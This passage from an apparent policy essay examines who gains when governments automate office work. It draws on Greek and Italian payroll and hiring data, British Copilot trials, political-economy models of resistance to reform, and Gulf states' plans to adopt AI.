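| Keeps ten clerks, who have less to do | +15,000 euros | Employees |
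| Keeps ten clerks, who answer requests sooner | +15,000 euros | Citizens |
| Leaves two posts empty, but the licence rises to 55,000 euros | −5,000 euros | The supplier |
| Moves two posts to the parks, where the mayor picks the staff | +15,000 euros | The mayor and the people hired |

The software works equally well in every row. In three of them the town spends 15,000 euros more, so nobody could tell from its accounts whether the clerks, the residents or the mayor had gained. Finding out would require records of waiting times, workloads and how the town filled each post.

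Citizens can also save time, apart from any staff time the office saves. If 5,000 people a year download a certificate, and each avoids a two-hour trip, they save 10,000 hours. If each certificate used to take a clerk ten minutes, the office saves only about 830 hours, or about half of one full-time job. A digital service can therefore be well worth having even if the payroll does not shrink.

### The Greek payroll since 2015

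Greece had 568,135 permanent public employees in autumn 2025, according to the newspaper Parapolitika. That is 0.2% more than at the end of 2015, when the crisis cuts had just reduced the total by almost a fifth. The population fell by about 4% over the same decade, so there are now slightly more permanent public employees per resident.

The hiring rule largely explains why the total is so stable. As the crisis eased, Greece relaxed its replacement ratio, and it now allows one permanent hire for each permanent employee who leaves. Under a 1:1 rule, the workforce stays level however much work the software takes over. To save money by reducing total staff, the government would have to change the rule or leave approved posts empty.

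The treasury may still have avoided some growth in staffing. Ministries and other bodies asked for 35,000 permanent posts for 2026, and the cabinet approved 19,489. Digital services may have made it easier to refuse the rest, but the roughly 15,500 rejected requests are a poor measure of how many posts software saved, because ministries that expect a refusal have a reason to ask for more than they need.

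Digitisation may also have saved work even though the payroll stayed level. The cuts had left some hospitals and schools short of staff, and without online services the state might have needed more people than it has now. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many more.

### Did clerks' posts become nurses' posts?

A more favourable reading of the Greek figures is that the total stayed level while its composition improved, because the state replaced retiring clerks with nurses, teachers and police officers. The hiring rule allows this because the government applies the ratio to the public sector as a whole, not to each body, as Kakouris (2026) reports from the 2027 budget in *Τσουνάμι 53.000 προσλήψεων στο Δημόσιο το 2027 αποκαλύπτει ο προϋπολογισμός*. The state can therefore move a vacant post from a registry to a hospital.

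The table shows where the permanent posts went. The hiring figures come from Pappous (2026), *Μπαράζ προσλήψεων στο Δημόσιο μέχρι το 2030*, and the figures for the cabinet's 2027 approvals come from the Greek news site Enikos. Both include entrants to military and police academies.

| Area | Hired in 2025 | Hired January to September 2026 | Approved for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 11,167 (47%) | 6,047 (41%) | Under "everything else" |
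| Health | 3,696 (16%) | 1,396 (10%) | 4,650 (22%) |
| Defence | 2,669 (11%) | 2,735 (19%) | 2,591 (12%) |
| Police and prisons | 2,144 (9%) | 1,679 (11%) | 1,341 (6%) |
| Local government | Under "everything else" | Under "everything else" | 3,845 (18%) |
| Everything else | 4,128 (17%) | 2,800 (19%) | 8,443 (40%) |
| Total | 23,804 | 14,657 | 20,870 |

In 2025 the ministries responsible for education, health, defence and the police took 83% of new permanent staff. Education's share looks especially high. It received almost half of that year's hires, while teachers made up roughly a quarter of the permanent workforce in 2016, according to the unions.

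These figures fit the favourable reading but don't establish it, because they leave out departures. If teachers also made up nearly half of the departures, the hires only replaced them and no posts moved. The hiring plans don't list departures by ministry or occupation.

The ministry a post belongs to is also only a rough guide to the work involved. The health posts for 2027 consist of 1,515 doctors and 3,135 "nursing and other staff", who may include hospital clerks. Many of the new permanent teachers had presumably already worked in schools as substitutes on fixed-term contracts, so their appointment gave them job security without adding to the number of teachers in classrooms.

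Approvals are an even weaker guide, because the state is slow to fill the posts. For 2026 the cabinet allotted 1,517 posts to military academies, nearly 2,000 to police cadets, special guards and firefighters, and the largest share, 5,228, to health, according to Carassava's *Greece to Hire Nearly 20,000 New Public Sector Workers in 2026*. By the end of September 2026 the health ministry had hired 1,396 permanent staff, and some of them probably filled posts approved in earlier years.

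The tax authority, AADE, runs one of the most digital parts of the Greek state. The cabinet approved 1,000 new posts for it in 2027, listed under auditing. AADE has also taken over farm subsidies, which adds to its work. Perhaps online filing reduced the work at tax office counters and the authority moved the effort to inspections. In that case honest taxpayers gained, and the treasury may have gained through higher revenue instead of a smaller wage bill. The approvals alone can't confirm this, since they don't show how many counter staff the authority has lost.

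The shift from clerical work to public services is plausible but unproven. Yearly counts of clerks who leave and join would show whether it happened.

### Why planned hires exceed departures

Greece's latest budget plan covers 2026 to 2030. According to Pappous, it forecasts 104,170 departures from public bodies and 144,715 hires, or about 1.4 hires per departure. The government nevertheless says it follows the 1:1 rule.

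Timing partly explains this. Suppose 100 people left in 2024 and the government approved 100 replacements, but only 60 of them started work that year. The other 40 start in 2026, when they appear as hires without matching departures. The plan spreads this backlog of approved but unfilled posts over its five years.

A public body may also hire outside the ratio to carry out a court decision, to replace temporary staff with permanent staff, or to fill a post with its own secured funding. Replacing a temporary employee adds nobody to the office, though it makes the post harder to cut later, while a specially funded post may add somebody. The plan's totals don't separate the backlog from these exceptions, so they don't show how much the workforce will grow. If all 40,545 additional hires were new people, the permanent workforce would be about 7% larger in 2030.

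The hiring backlog seems to have carried over from one plan to the next instead of shrinking as people started work. Protothema's *Multiannual Program 2026–2029* reported that the previous year's plan expected 148,533 hires and 109,540 departures between 2025 and 2029, an excess of 38,993, which is nearly the same as in the new plan. That plan forecast 31,434 hires in 2025 and 35,840 in 2026, but the state made 23,804 permanent appointments in 2025 and 14,657 in the first nine months of 2026. The plans may include some staff whom the later figures leave out, but late hiring probably explains much of the difference, and each late hire is added to the next plan's total.

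Headlines about 145,000 hires therefore exaggerate the growth of the Greek state. They are also weak evidence that software is replacing state employees, since the government doesn't plan to shrink the workforce.

### Posts that politicians can refill

Fixed-term posts are the most useful to politicians. On 30 September 2026, the Greek cabinet set a ceiling of 29,344 such posts for 2027, according to Madata.GR's *Εγκρίθηκαν χιλιάδες προσλήψεις στο δημόσιο για το 2027* (2026). Less than two months later, the figure in the budget report was 32,037.

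The government has raised the ceiling before. It set the 2025 ceiling at 22,344 posts and then raised it to 29,344. Pappous explains that this was mainly because the ordinary budget took over the pay of some substitute teachers from the public investment budget, so most of the increase was a change in bookkeeping. The government set the 2026 ceiling at 29,344 and then raised it to 32,037 to cover needs that arose during the year. This increase of 2,693 posts looks more like real growth.

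Greece expects to hold a national election in 2027, and Kakouris presents the 53,000 permanent and temporary posts planned for that year as a pre-election "tsunami". The yearly figures give this only limited support. The budget estimates about 21,000 permanent hires in 2027, fewer than the 23,804 made in 2025, and the number of temporary posts is level with 2026. A government can still use an ordinary number of posts for political ends, for example by announcing them shortly before the vote.

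The totals also do not show that savings from digitisation paid for any of these posts. To trace the gain to a politician, a researcher would need to find offices where software reduced the work and then follow the freed money or posts. The researcher could then check, as the Brazilian studies did, whether the new jobs went to the governing party's supporters. Nobody seems to have done this for Greece or Italy.

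### What employees received

Greek public employees are getting raises for reasons unrelated to software. Basic pay is due to rise by 40 euros a month in April 2027, and a Christmas bonus of 500 euros will return that year, according to Skai.gr's *Προϋπολογισμός 2027* (2026). The government links public pay to the minimum wage, so a clerk whose work has been transformed by software receives the same basic increase as a school caretaker. Pappous estimates that these general increases will eventually cost 1.35 billion euros a year and the Christmas bonus 433 million.

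A separate scheme does reward performance. The government doubled its budget to 40 million euros for 2025, and some employees could receive up to a month's salary. Divided among all permanent staff, that would be about 70 euros each, so the scheme can only make a noticeable difference if most employees get nothing. Its published outline doesn't tie the money to digital work, so an employee might earn a bonus for helping to put a procedure online or for meeting an unrelated target.

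Italy links savings to staff pay more directly. A 2011 law allows public bodies to draw up three-year savings plans, which can include digitisation, and to put up to half of the additional savings into the fund for staff bonuses. If a town saved 20,000 euros a year on paper and postage, its employees could share up to 10,000. The savings must be real and certified, which may discourage small towns from drawing up plans. There appears to be no national figure for how much employees have earned from digital projects this way.

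Employees may have gained more from easier work than from higher pay. A clerk's job is better without a morning of retyping tax numbers, and more comfortable if little work is left. Other employees' jobs have probably become harder, because online forms handle the simple cases and leave them with the complicated ones and the angry applicants. Neither country seems to have measured whether more jobs became easier or harder.

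### What citizens received

The benefit to citizens is the easiest to see but is still largely unmeasured. The Greek government handles a billion digital transactions a year. Estimating how much time they save would require knowing how many replaced a visit, how long those visits took, and how much time people now spend using the website or phoning a relative for help with it.

The gain is also uneven. A shopkeeper in Athens who signs a declaration on a phone saves a morning, but a widow in a mountain village may pay an accountant to handle hers, taking on the expense of some of the work the office used to do. The average gain would hide this transfer from people who need help to people who don't.

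The gain from Portugal's automatic electricity discount is better documented, because it saved poor households money and the state could count the households that received it. Comparable evidence for Greece and Italy would be the time from application to decision before and after a service went online, along with a count of the people who never managed to apply.

### What suppliers received

Suppliers' income is better documented than anyone else's gain because contracts have a price. Suppliers receive 109.1 million euros for the Greek central cloud, for example, but their profit is smaller because part of that money pays for equipment and engineers' work. The price also doesn't show what the government would have spent on its old systems.

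Italy's largest project of this kind is the Polo Strategico Nazionale, a group of data centres for sensitive public records. In 2022 the government gave a 13-year concession to a company set up for the purpose. The telecoms company TIM holds 45% of it, the defence company Leonardo 25%, the state investment bank CDP 20%, and Sogei, the finance ministry's own technology company, 10%. The state therefore receives part of any profit as a shareholder, so supplier and treasury are less clearly separate than in the example of the town.

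The length of such a contract matters because moving thousands of databases is expensive. Once a public body's records and procedures depend on one company's system, the company can ask for more at renewal, up to roughly the cost of leaving. The supplier in the table captured most of the saving this way. Nothing published establishes that this has happened on a large scale in Greece or Italy, but the risk grows as recovery money runs out.

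Citizens may end up paying suppliers too. For years most Italians got their SPID digital identity free, but since 2025 several of the companies that issue it have begun charging users a few euros a year. People can use their electronic identity card instead, but some residents now pay a company for a login that saves their town's clerks time.

Both countries publish contract awards, so researchers could add up what the state pays for software and compare it with changes in staff and service in the same offices. The spending would be fairly easy to compile, but the comparison would be difficult because few offices recorded how long their work took before they began using the software.

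### A shift towards experts in the United States

Outside Southern Europe, there is some evidence on how the mix of public jobs changes. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, followed US federal agencies over 23 quarters, from early 2019 to late 2024. They calculated each agency's AI exposure by taking a fixed score for every occupation and averaging it over the agency's staff:

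agency's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × exposure score)

They then compared changes in this average with changes in the shares of "routine" jobs (administrative, clerical and manual) and "expert" jobs (professional and technical). With controls for age, education, length of service and type of appointment, an increase of one standard deviation in an agency's exposure went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the routine share and a rise of 1.5 points in the expert share. Pay also became more compressed, with the median salary rising relative to the mean.

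The study can't show that AI caused this, and Pieroni and Rossello Roig don't claim that it did. The occupation scores never change, so an agency's exposure can rise only when its mix of staff changes. If AI had been the cause, the gain would have gone mainly into expert posts, with little returning to the treasury.

Suppose an agency has 50 clerks with an AI exposure score of 0.5 and 50 analysts with a score of 0.9. Ten clerks retire and the agency hires ten analysts instead. Average exposure rises from 0.70 to 0.74 and the share of routine jobs falls from 50% to 40%, although nobody has used AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig point out that the scores and the job categories come from separate sources, which makes the link between exposure and routine jobs less automatic than in this example. Even so, both measures reflect the same change in staff. Most of the period also came before language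 models were common in offices.

The pay result needs similar care, because a change in the mix of jobs can make pay look more compressed, as measured by the ratio of median to mean pay, without anyone getting a raise or a cut. Take an office with three clerks on 40,000 dollars and two analysts on 80,000 and 100,000. The median is 40,000 and the mean 60,000, a ratio of 0.67. If an analyst on 80,000 replaces one clerk, the median becomes 80,000 and the mean 68,000, a ratio of 1.18. The federal data don't show pay differences within a grade, so they can't establish whether individual employees shared in any productivity gain.

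The results also concern shares, and the routine share can fall either because clerks leave or because the agency adds experts while keeping every clerk. These two changes affect a treasury very differently.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig add a model of why agencies might behave this way. The head of an agency benefits from a large budget and staff, while job protection prevents the number of routine employees from falling below a floor. Once an agency reaches that floor, AI can no longer replace clerks, and its main use is to make experts more productive, which gives the head a reason to hire more of them. Elected politicians, for their part, allow AI only when

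value of better service − cost of the technology > resistance from organised groups + political cost of visible changes in staffing

The last term should be larger just before an election, so the model predicts that governments will delay adoption then. This fits well with the earlier evidence on patronage, since a manager who values headcount will turn saved time into new posts. But the model assumes that AI replaces routine work and complements expert work. The federal figures are consistent with that assumption but don't test it, because they don't record which agencies adopted AI.

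### British civil servants and Copilot

In a British government trial from October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service, which oversees shared technology for British departments, reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates.

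Saving 26 minutes a day would free about 6% of a civil servant's working day. Across 20,000 people, that would equal the full working time of nearly 1,200 employees. But users estimated the saving themselves, and the trial didn't compare them with similar colleagues who lacked the tool. People may find it hard to judge how long a task would otherwise have taken, especially if they like the software. The trial also didn't track what users did with the 26 minutes.

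The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own pilot, which ran over the same months with 1,000 licences, most of them given to volunteers. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, combined diaries and interviews with tasks that let evaluators compare users with non-users. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They also wrote better emails but saved very little time on them. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than non-users, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

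The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. Colleagues who didn't have Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who did. This doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because the pilot was short, few people did the observed tasks, and a department that writes policy has no simple count of output. A pilot in an office that decides housing claims could count correct decisions per week, and might have detected an effect that this one missed. The tool is also out of date, since AI agents in late 2026 can do far more than the Copilot of 2024.

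The two results are compatible. Saving twenty-six minutes, spread over a day, may let somebody answer a few more emails, read a paper more carefully or leave on time. None of these reduces the payroll, and a department would have to reorganise its work to combine the saved time into a whole post. Until then, the gain goes to the employee or to whoever receives their better work.

The supplier is paid whether or not the time saved lowers the department's spending. A Microsoft Copilot licence had an original list price of roughly 300 pounds a year. If an official costs 50,000 pounds a year and works 1,600 hours, the licence is worth buying once it saves about ten hours a year, or less than three minutes a day. By that calculation, even a modest part of the reported time savings would justify the purchase. But the department still pays the full salary as well as the licence, so its spending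 rises unless it gives up a post, avoids a hire or spends less on something else.

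## Which ways of automating could win enough support?

In principle, a government could automate office work and compensate everyone who loses from it using only part of the savings. Such a plan may still fail because voters can't tell whether they will gain from it or because politicians fear losing power.

### Voters who can't tell whether they will gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit a majority. Its example was trade, but the proportions apply equally to a town of 100 voters deciding whether to automate its offices.

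| Group | Voters | What automation would bring | What each voter expects | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents whose jobs are safe | 40 | All gain 200 euros a year | +200 euros | Yes |
| Office workers | 60 | 20 gain 200 euros and 40 lose 200 euros | −67 euros | No |

Sixty people would gain, and the town would be 4,000 euros a year better off. But the office workers don't know which 20 of them will get the better jobs. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 200 euros and a two-in-three chance of losing 200, so all 60 office workers vote no. They would do so even if they cared only about their own average outcome and everyone knew that most people would benefit.

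People may also make the opposite mistake and vote for a reform that then hurts most of them. Uncertainty still favours leaving things as they are, because these voters will find out and can repeal the reform, whereas a town that rejects automation never learns who would have gained.

People also have less reason to support a reform that they expect the next government to undo. In the model, workers pay for retraining before they know how well they will do in a new job, and they may not recover that cost if the reform is short-lived. A Greek clerk who saw the dismissals of 2013 reversed in 2015 might sensibly wait for an election before retraining.

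Publishing a list of the posts that will change would reduce the uncertainty. In the example, the 20 office workers who stand to gain would switch sides, and the plan would pass by 60 votes to 40. But 40 people would also learn exactly what they were about to lose, and they might well occupy the town hall in protest. The model includes votes but not how strongly people feel, which is a serious limitation for a dispute about jobs.

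The 60 winners could instead promise to compensate the 40 losers, which would take only 8,000 of the 12,000 euros the winners gain between them. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and may stop paying.

### Politicians who fear for their power

When an office is automated, the clerks may lose income and the councillor who placed them may lose influence. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that people who stand to lose influence are more likely to stop a new technology than people who stand to lose only money. Those who lose only money often lack the power to stop it, as the Luddites found when machines replaced skilled weavers. People who have power and expect to keep it can let the technology in and tax the gains.

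In their model the ruler also owns the business that the technology would replace. The ruler blocks it when

(q − s) × T + π − s × G > C

where q is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, s is the chance after allowing it, T is the value of holding office, π is the profit from the old business, G is what the ruler could collect from the new one, and C is the cost of blocking.

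Suppose a mayor values another term at 100 and has no private business to protect, so π is zero. Automation would cut the chance of re-election from 60% to 50% because the mayor would have fewer jobs to give out. It would also free savings worth 15 to a mayor who stays in office. The left side is 0.1 × 100 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so the mayor blocks the software if doing so costs less than 2.5. If the savings were worth 30, the left side would be −5 and the mayor would accept the software. A national government that keeps all the savings therefore gives mayors a reason to resist.

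Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that taxpayers can solve the problem by promising the mayor something in return for the lost patronage, because a mayor who has given up the means of winning elections can no longer make anyone keep that promise.

In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and Germany 5,856, while the Russian Empire had 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. In all four, landowners stood to lose money from industry. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that landowners in Britain and Germany tolerated it because they expected to keep their political power, while Russian and Austrian elites feared that railways would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and four countries are too few to confirm it.

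Acemoglu and Robinson later added, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), that elites are unlikely to block change when they are firmly entrenched or when political competition is strong. Greek and Italian mayors face real competition, but this should favour automation only if voters punish them for an old-fashioned registry, and many voters will care more about a relative's contract.

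### Leaving posts empty

Attrition avoids much of this trouble, because current employees know they will keep their jobs. In autumn 2025 Greece had 568,135 permanent public employees. The government's plan from that November projected 21,644 departures a year from 2027 to 2029, Protothema reported. How much the workforce would shrink depends on how many of those leaving the state replaced.

| Departures replaced | Posts removed in ten years | Share of permanent staff |
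|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Three in four | 54,110 | 10% |
| Half | 108,220 | 19% |
| One in five | 173,152 | 30% |
| None | 216,440 | 38% |

Replacing half of those who leave would shrink the workforce by about as much as the debt crisis did, but over ten years instead of six. This estimate is rough because the departures may include people outside the permanent total. The newer plan for 2026 to 2030 also implies slightly fewer departures, which would lower the estimate from 19% to about 18%.

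These figures also cover teachers, nurses and police officers, most of whose work AI can't do. If a quarter of the permanent staff do office work and leave at the same rate as everyone else, replacing half of those who leave would remove about 27,000 posts in ten years, or 5% of the whole workforce. Replacing none would remove 38% of office posts. Ledingham and colleagues estimate that AI could do 36% of the average British civil service job, so attrition could roughly keep pace with the technology as it stood in early 2026.

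Italy could move faster, at least in its ministries. In 2023, 56% of its central administration staff were 55 or older. The normal retirement age is about 67, so nearly all of them will have left by 2035, and replacing only half would shrink the central administration by about 28%. In a country with the average OECD age structure, the same rule would shrink it by 13% or 14%. In Greece, about 19% of permanent staff are expected to leave over five years, which gives a rough idea of how many are near the end of their careers.

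The savings come slowly. Replacing only half of the leavers would have removed under 8% of Greek posts over a four-year parliamentary term. A government would have to defend the policy from the start and leave most of the savings to its successors. Estevez and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their case studies of government automation, where the need for staff fell gradually.

Cutting jobs through attrition hurts young applicants. Replacing only half of the staff who leave would close about 10,800 permanent posts a year to them, more than twice as many as the national hiring body offered graduates in its notice of June 2026. But the government would face less opposition because nobody can say who would have got those posts. If ten people compete for each post, closing it takes away a one-in-ten chance from each of them, which is unlikely to be enough to start a protest camp.

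That makes attrition easier to carry out, but not fairer. A 58-year-old keeps a secure salary while a 25-year-old loses the chance of one, perhaps after spending two years studying for an examination that the state then doesn't hold. In southern Italy, where public jobs tend to run in families, a clerk whose own job is safe may still oppose a hiring limit for a daughter's sake.

### Moving posts to services that need staff

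If the state moves a vacant post to another service instead of closing it, young people still have a job to apply for. For example, when a registry clerk retires, software takes over much of the work and the salary pays for a nurse. Unions keep the same number of members, and patients may notice an extra nurse more than taxpayers would notice a small saving.

In Greece, under the same assumption about office staff, giving the health service half of the posts that fall vacant would add about 27,000 posts in ten years, roughly as many as the vacancies the hospital workers' union counted in 2015. The health service would still have to recruit nurses to fill them, which may require better pay.

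The treasury saves nothing by moving posts, and it also has to pay for the software. Moving a post from a mountain town to a city hospital can hurt the town's shops, which lose the income from that salary. A graduate who hoped for an office job can't take a nursing post instead. The loss is smaller than under attrition, but some towns and graduates are still worse off.

Moving current employees to other work is harder than moving vacant posts. A registry clerk could learn to help residents with online forms or inspect food businesses, but not to treat patients. Greek employees also have reason to distrust transfers, because the 2013 mobility scheme ended in dismissal for some of them. The government could make a more credible offer by giving the clerk the new post before abolishing the old one, so that the clerk does not have to rely on a promise.

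Cyprus's finance ministry wants to move staff between services more easily and is reviewing posts created in different circumstances so that it can abolish those it no longer needs, according to Politis' *Public Service Set for Overhaul*. It also wants permanent staff to meet permanent needs, which would leave fewer temporary contracts to renew as favours. The head of the public servants' union, Stratis Matthaiou, welcomed the modernisation and said that several measures reflected the union's own proposals, but that existing rights were not up for negotiation. These are still plans, so it isn't yet clear whether the review will close any posts.

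Politicians may like this route because it can preserve their patronage. A mayor who can move a clerk's post to the parks and choose who fills it still has a job to hand out. The route limits patronage only if the new post is filled by examination or by someone outside the town hall.

### Pressure from lenders and the EU

Outsiders can increase the loss from blocking a reform, which is C in the formula. Acemoglu and Robinson list external threats among the things that weaken resistance, and their earlier paper gives the example of Russia, whose rulers became more willing to industrialise after losing the Crimean War. Greece's lenders had a similar effect when they made their loans conditional on a smaller public sector.

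The pressure ended with the loans, and only some of its results lasted. Greece rehired many dismissed employees even before the lenders left, but its permanent workforce has stayed small and the independent tax authority has survived. Perhaps this is because dismissed employees could campaign to get their jobs back, while nobody in particular was waiting to fill the posts of those who had retired. By the time the lenders left, many Greeks were also used to filing their taxes online.

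Fernandez and Rodrik's theory similarly predicts that a reform can gain support once it is in place, because the winners then know who they are. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. Outside pressure can therefore have a lasting effect if it gets a useful service running for long enough that people would miss it. It is much less likely to keep dismissals from being reversed.

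The EU's recovery fund was better suited to that because it offered money for new services instead of demanding cuts. But it paid Italian towns for installing systems, regardless of what they did with their staff, and the EU will have less influence over them after the last payments. A future fund could hold back part of the money for two years and pay it only if residents use the service and the town has filled any freed posts through open competition.

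Conditions set by foreign lenders also create a political problem. A government can blame the lenders for unpopular measures, but then nobody at home has argued for those measures, and an opposition party can promise to undo them.

### Would cash make people less dependent on politicians?

Sending households money would replace a job's income more directly. The best evidence on whether this also weakens clientelism comes from an experiment with water tanks.

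*Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in the dry north-east of Brazil, where poor families often ask local politicians for medicine or water. The researchers selected 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water, in 425 neighbourhoods across 40 municipalities. They chose 189 of the neighbourhoods at random, and a charity built cisterns for the participating households there. Each cistern held up to 16,000 litres of rainwater or water delivered by truck, and cost about 1,000 dollars. Local politicians had no say in who got one.

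The researchers interviewed adults in these households after the municipal elections of 2012 and again a year later. In the comparison group, 17.7% had asked a politician for a private benefit. The cisterns lowered the share by 3.0 percentage points, or 17%. The drop was almost as large excluding requests for water, and it was the same size in the election year and the year after.

The whole effect came from people who had talked to a politician at least monthly before the campaign, which suggests they probably had a continuing relationship with one. Their requests fell by 10.9 points, or 38%, while other people's did not change.

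A cistern also lowered the chance of voting for a mayor seeking re-election, by an estimated 10.1 percentage points. Ballots in Brazil are secret, but the researchers knew which voting machine each person used, so they compared machines at the same polling place that served different numbers of people from the cistern group. Incumbents have the most favours to offer, so the drop fits the idea that households with cisterns needed those favours less.

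By late 2013, 91% of the treatment households had a cistern, but 65% of the comparison households had obtained one elsewhere, so the experiment probably understates the effect of owning one. *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) notes that another group of researchers rechecked the work and disputed some details but found that the overall message remained the same.

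The study is good evidence that people ask for fewer favours when they are less exposed to bad luck. It is weaker evidence about replacing state jobs with cash, because households received cisterns rather than money, medicine is a much smaller favour than a salary, and about five-sixths of the requests continued. Politicians also did not decide who received a cistern and could not take it away after an election, but they could easily have both powers over a cash benefit.

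### Italy's citizenship income

In 2019, Italy introduced a large cash benefit, the *reddito di cittadinanza* (citizenship income). The Five Star Movement had promised it in the 2018 election, when the party did best in the South. A single tenant with no other income could receive up to 780 euros a month. More than a million households were soon receiving it, most of them in the South and the islands.

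Entitlement depended on published rules on income, wealth and residence, and the social security institute made the payments. A councillor could help somebody fill in the form but couldn't award the benefit, so local politicians had much less to trade than they did with jobs. The benefit still won votes, but for the party that had promised it to everyone who qualified. Every eligible household could apply, so no experiment like the Brazilian one can show whether recipients asked for fewer favours.

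The state also hired about 3,000 "navigators" on fixed-term contracts to help the scheme's recipients find work. The government extended the contracts several times, and the navigators campaigned to keep their jobs until the contracts ran out in 2022.

That autumn a coalition led by Giorgia Meloni won the national election. It limited the benefit to seven months in 2023 for people it considered able to work, and that July about 169,000 households learned by text message that their payments had stopped. The benefit ended for everyone at the end of that year. Families with children, disabled members or people over 60 could apply for a new allowance, while other poor adults could get 350 euros a month for up to a year if they took part in training or similar activities.

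A southern family could easily conclude that a permanent public post was more secure than the benefit, since the 2019 law behind the benefit was gone within five years and a post obtained that year was still there. The benefit also paid a single person at most 9,360 euros a year, less than a third of the average pre-tax salary for a permanent job in local government.

Cash can reach more people than a job can. If a town saves 25,000 euros by automating a clerk's post, it can pay 2,500 euros each to ten poor households. That is fairer than one salary for a family that may already have another public employee. But the ten households won't defend 2,500 euros as fiercely as one family defends a salary, and if the payments follow a rule, none of them owes the mayor anything. For these reasons cash may weaken clientelism, but they also make it unattractive to politicians who rely on clientelism.

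### What happens to citizens' jobs in the Gulf?

The Gulf states use public jobs to distribute oil revenue to citizens. In Kuwait, 397,165 citizens had public jobs at the end of June 2026, or 80.1% of Kuwaitis in work, according to Global Payroll Association's *Public-private employment divide persists*. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies.

Kuwait is trying to make more room for citizens on the public payroll. In September 2026 it ended the jobs of 62 foreign support staff in the justice system, as part of a plan to reserve such posts for Kuwaitis, according to Arab Times' *Kuwaitization Axes 62 More Expat Judicial Jobs* (2026). Citizens already held nearly all the posts in 17 public bodies that August, according to Khaberni's *التكويت يلامس %100 في 17 جهة* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait aims to modernize govt operations through AI* (2026) describes government plans to also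 use AI to improve services and make decisions more accurate.

These aims will be harder to combine over time. A Gulf government can automate a foreigner's post without taking a job from any citizen, but once citizens hold every clerical post in an office, any clerical job that AI makes unnecessary there will be a citizen's.

Kuwait's finances add to the pressure. In April 2026, the World Bank expected the country's economy to shrink by 6.4% that year because of conflict in the region, and put youth unemployment in 2025 at 15.1%. The IMF (2026) advised Kuwait to cap public hiring and gradually reduce the large public wage premium, partly to encourage citizens to look for private jobs. Kuwait has large savings abroad and doesn't depend on IMF loans, so it can ignore the advice in a way Greece could not. According to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit*,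 the deficit is pushing the government to hire less, but political pressure stands in the way of radical changes to salaries.

The United Arab Emirates has gone much further with AI. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May the cabinet chose the first services to convert and approved training for 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office reported.

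In late November the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that its targets include cutting the time government operations take by at least half and making results more accurate. The published targets do not include staff cuts. *We need AI to make government more human, not less* (Al Naqbi, 2026), an opinion article about Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, presents AI as a way to free employees for more complex work rather than replace them.

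The official plan for Emirati employees is to keep and retrain them. Much of the time an operation takes may be spent with a file waiting in a queue, so halving that time wouldn't necessarily leave half the staff with nothing to do. But if AI agents run half of the government's operations by April 2028, many employees will need different work. The plans describe their training in more detail than their future duties.

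Acemoglu and Robinson explain the UAE's speed by the fact that its rulers don't depend on winning elections, so automation hardly threatens their power, and they can afford to go on paying salaries. Kuwait, by contrast, had an assertive elected parliament until the emir suspended it in 2024, and its ministers had learned to be careful about public pay. Wealth and administrative skill may matter as much as politics, though. The UAE's plan is also still mostly a set of targets.

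Kuwait has long paid a monthly supplement to citizens who take private jobs, and the UAE has done so since 2021. These supplements keep people in work and let the state share its revenue without creating more public jobs. Yet four in five working Kuwaitis are still in the public sector, so Kuwait's supplement evidently doesn't outweigh the pay, security and shorter hours of a public job.

### Keeping some posts openly as social employment

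People value a state job for more than the salary. It gives a clerk somewhere to go in the morning, colleagues to talk to and an answer when somebody asks what they do. A bank will also lend more readily to someone with a permanent contract than to someone who relies on a benefit that the next parliament may abolish.

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Most families received some benefit, but people read less, met less often and lost track of time. More recently, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment in Bangladesh that offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and others cash without work. The work improved their mental wellbeing much more than the cash did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees who are not otherwise allowed to work are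 an extreme case, but the finding suggests that a job provides more than a wage.

The objection is weaker when a job has no real duties. A clerk who spends four-fifths of the day waiting for something to do has security and company, but perhaps little sense of purpose. Someone whose job is to approve decisions that a machine has already got right may also feel little purpose.

A government could therefore openly keep some posts mainly because people need work. Austria tried this in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda had done her study. From 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a paid job to every long-term unemployed person there. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more income and security, a better-structured day and more social contact, though their physical health did not change. The programme was small and voluntary,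 so it doesn't show that a whole region could rely on such jobs.

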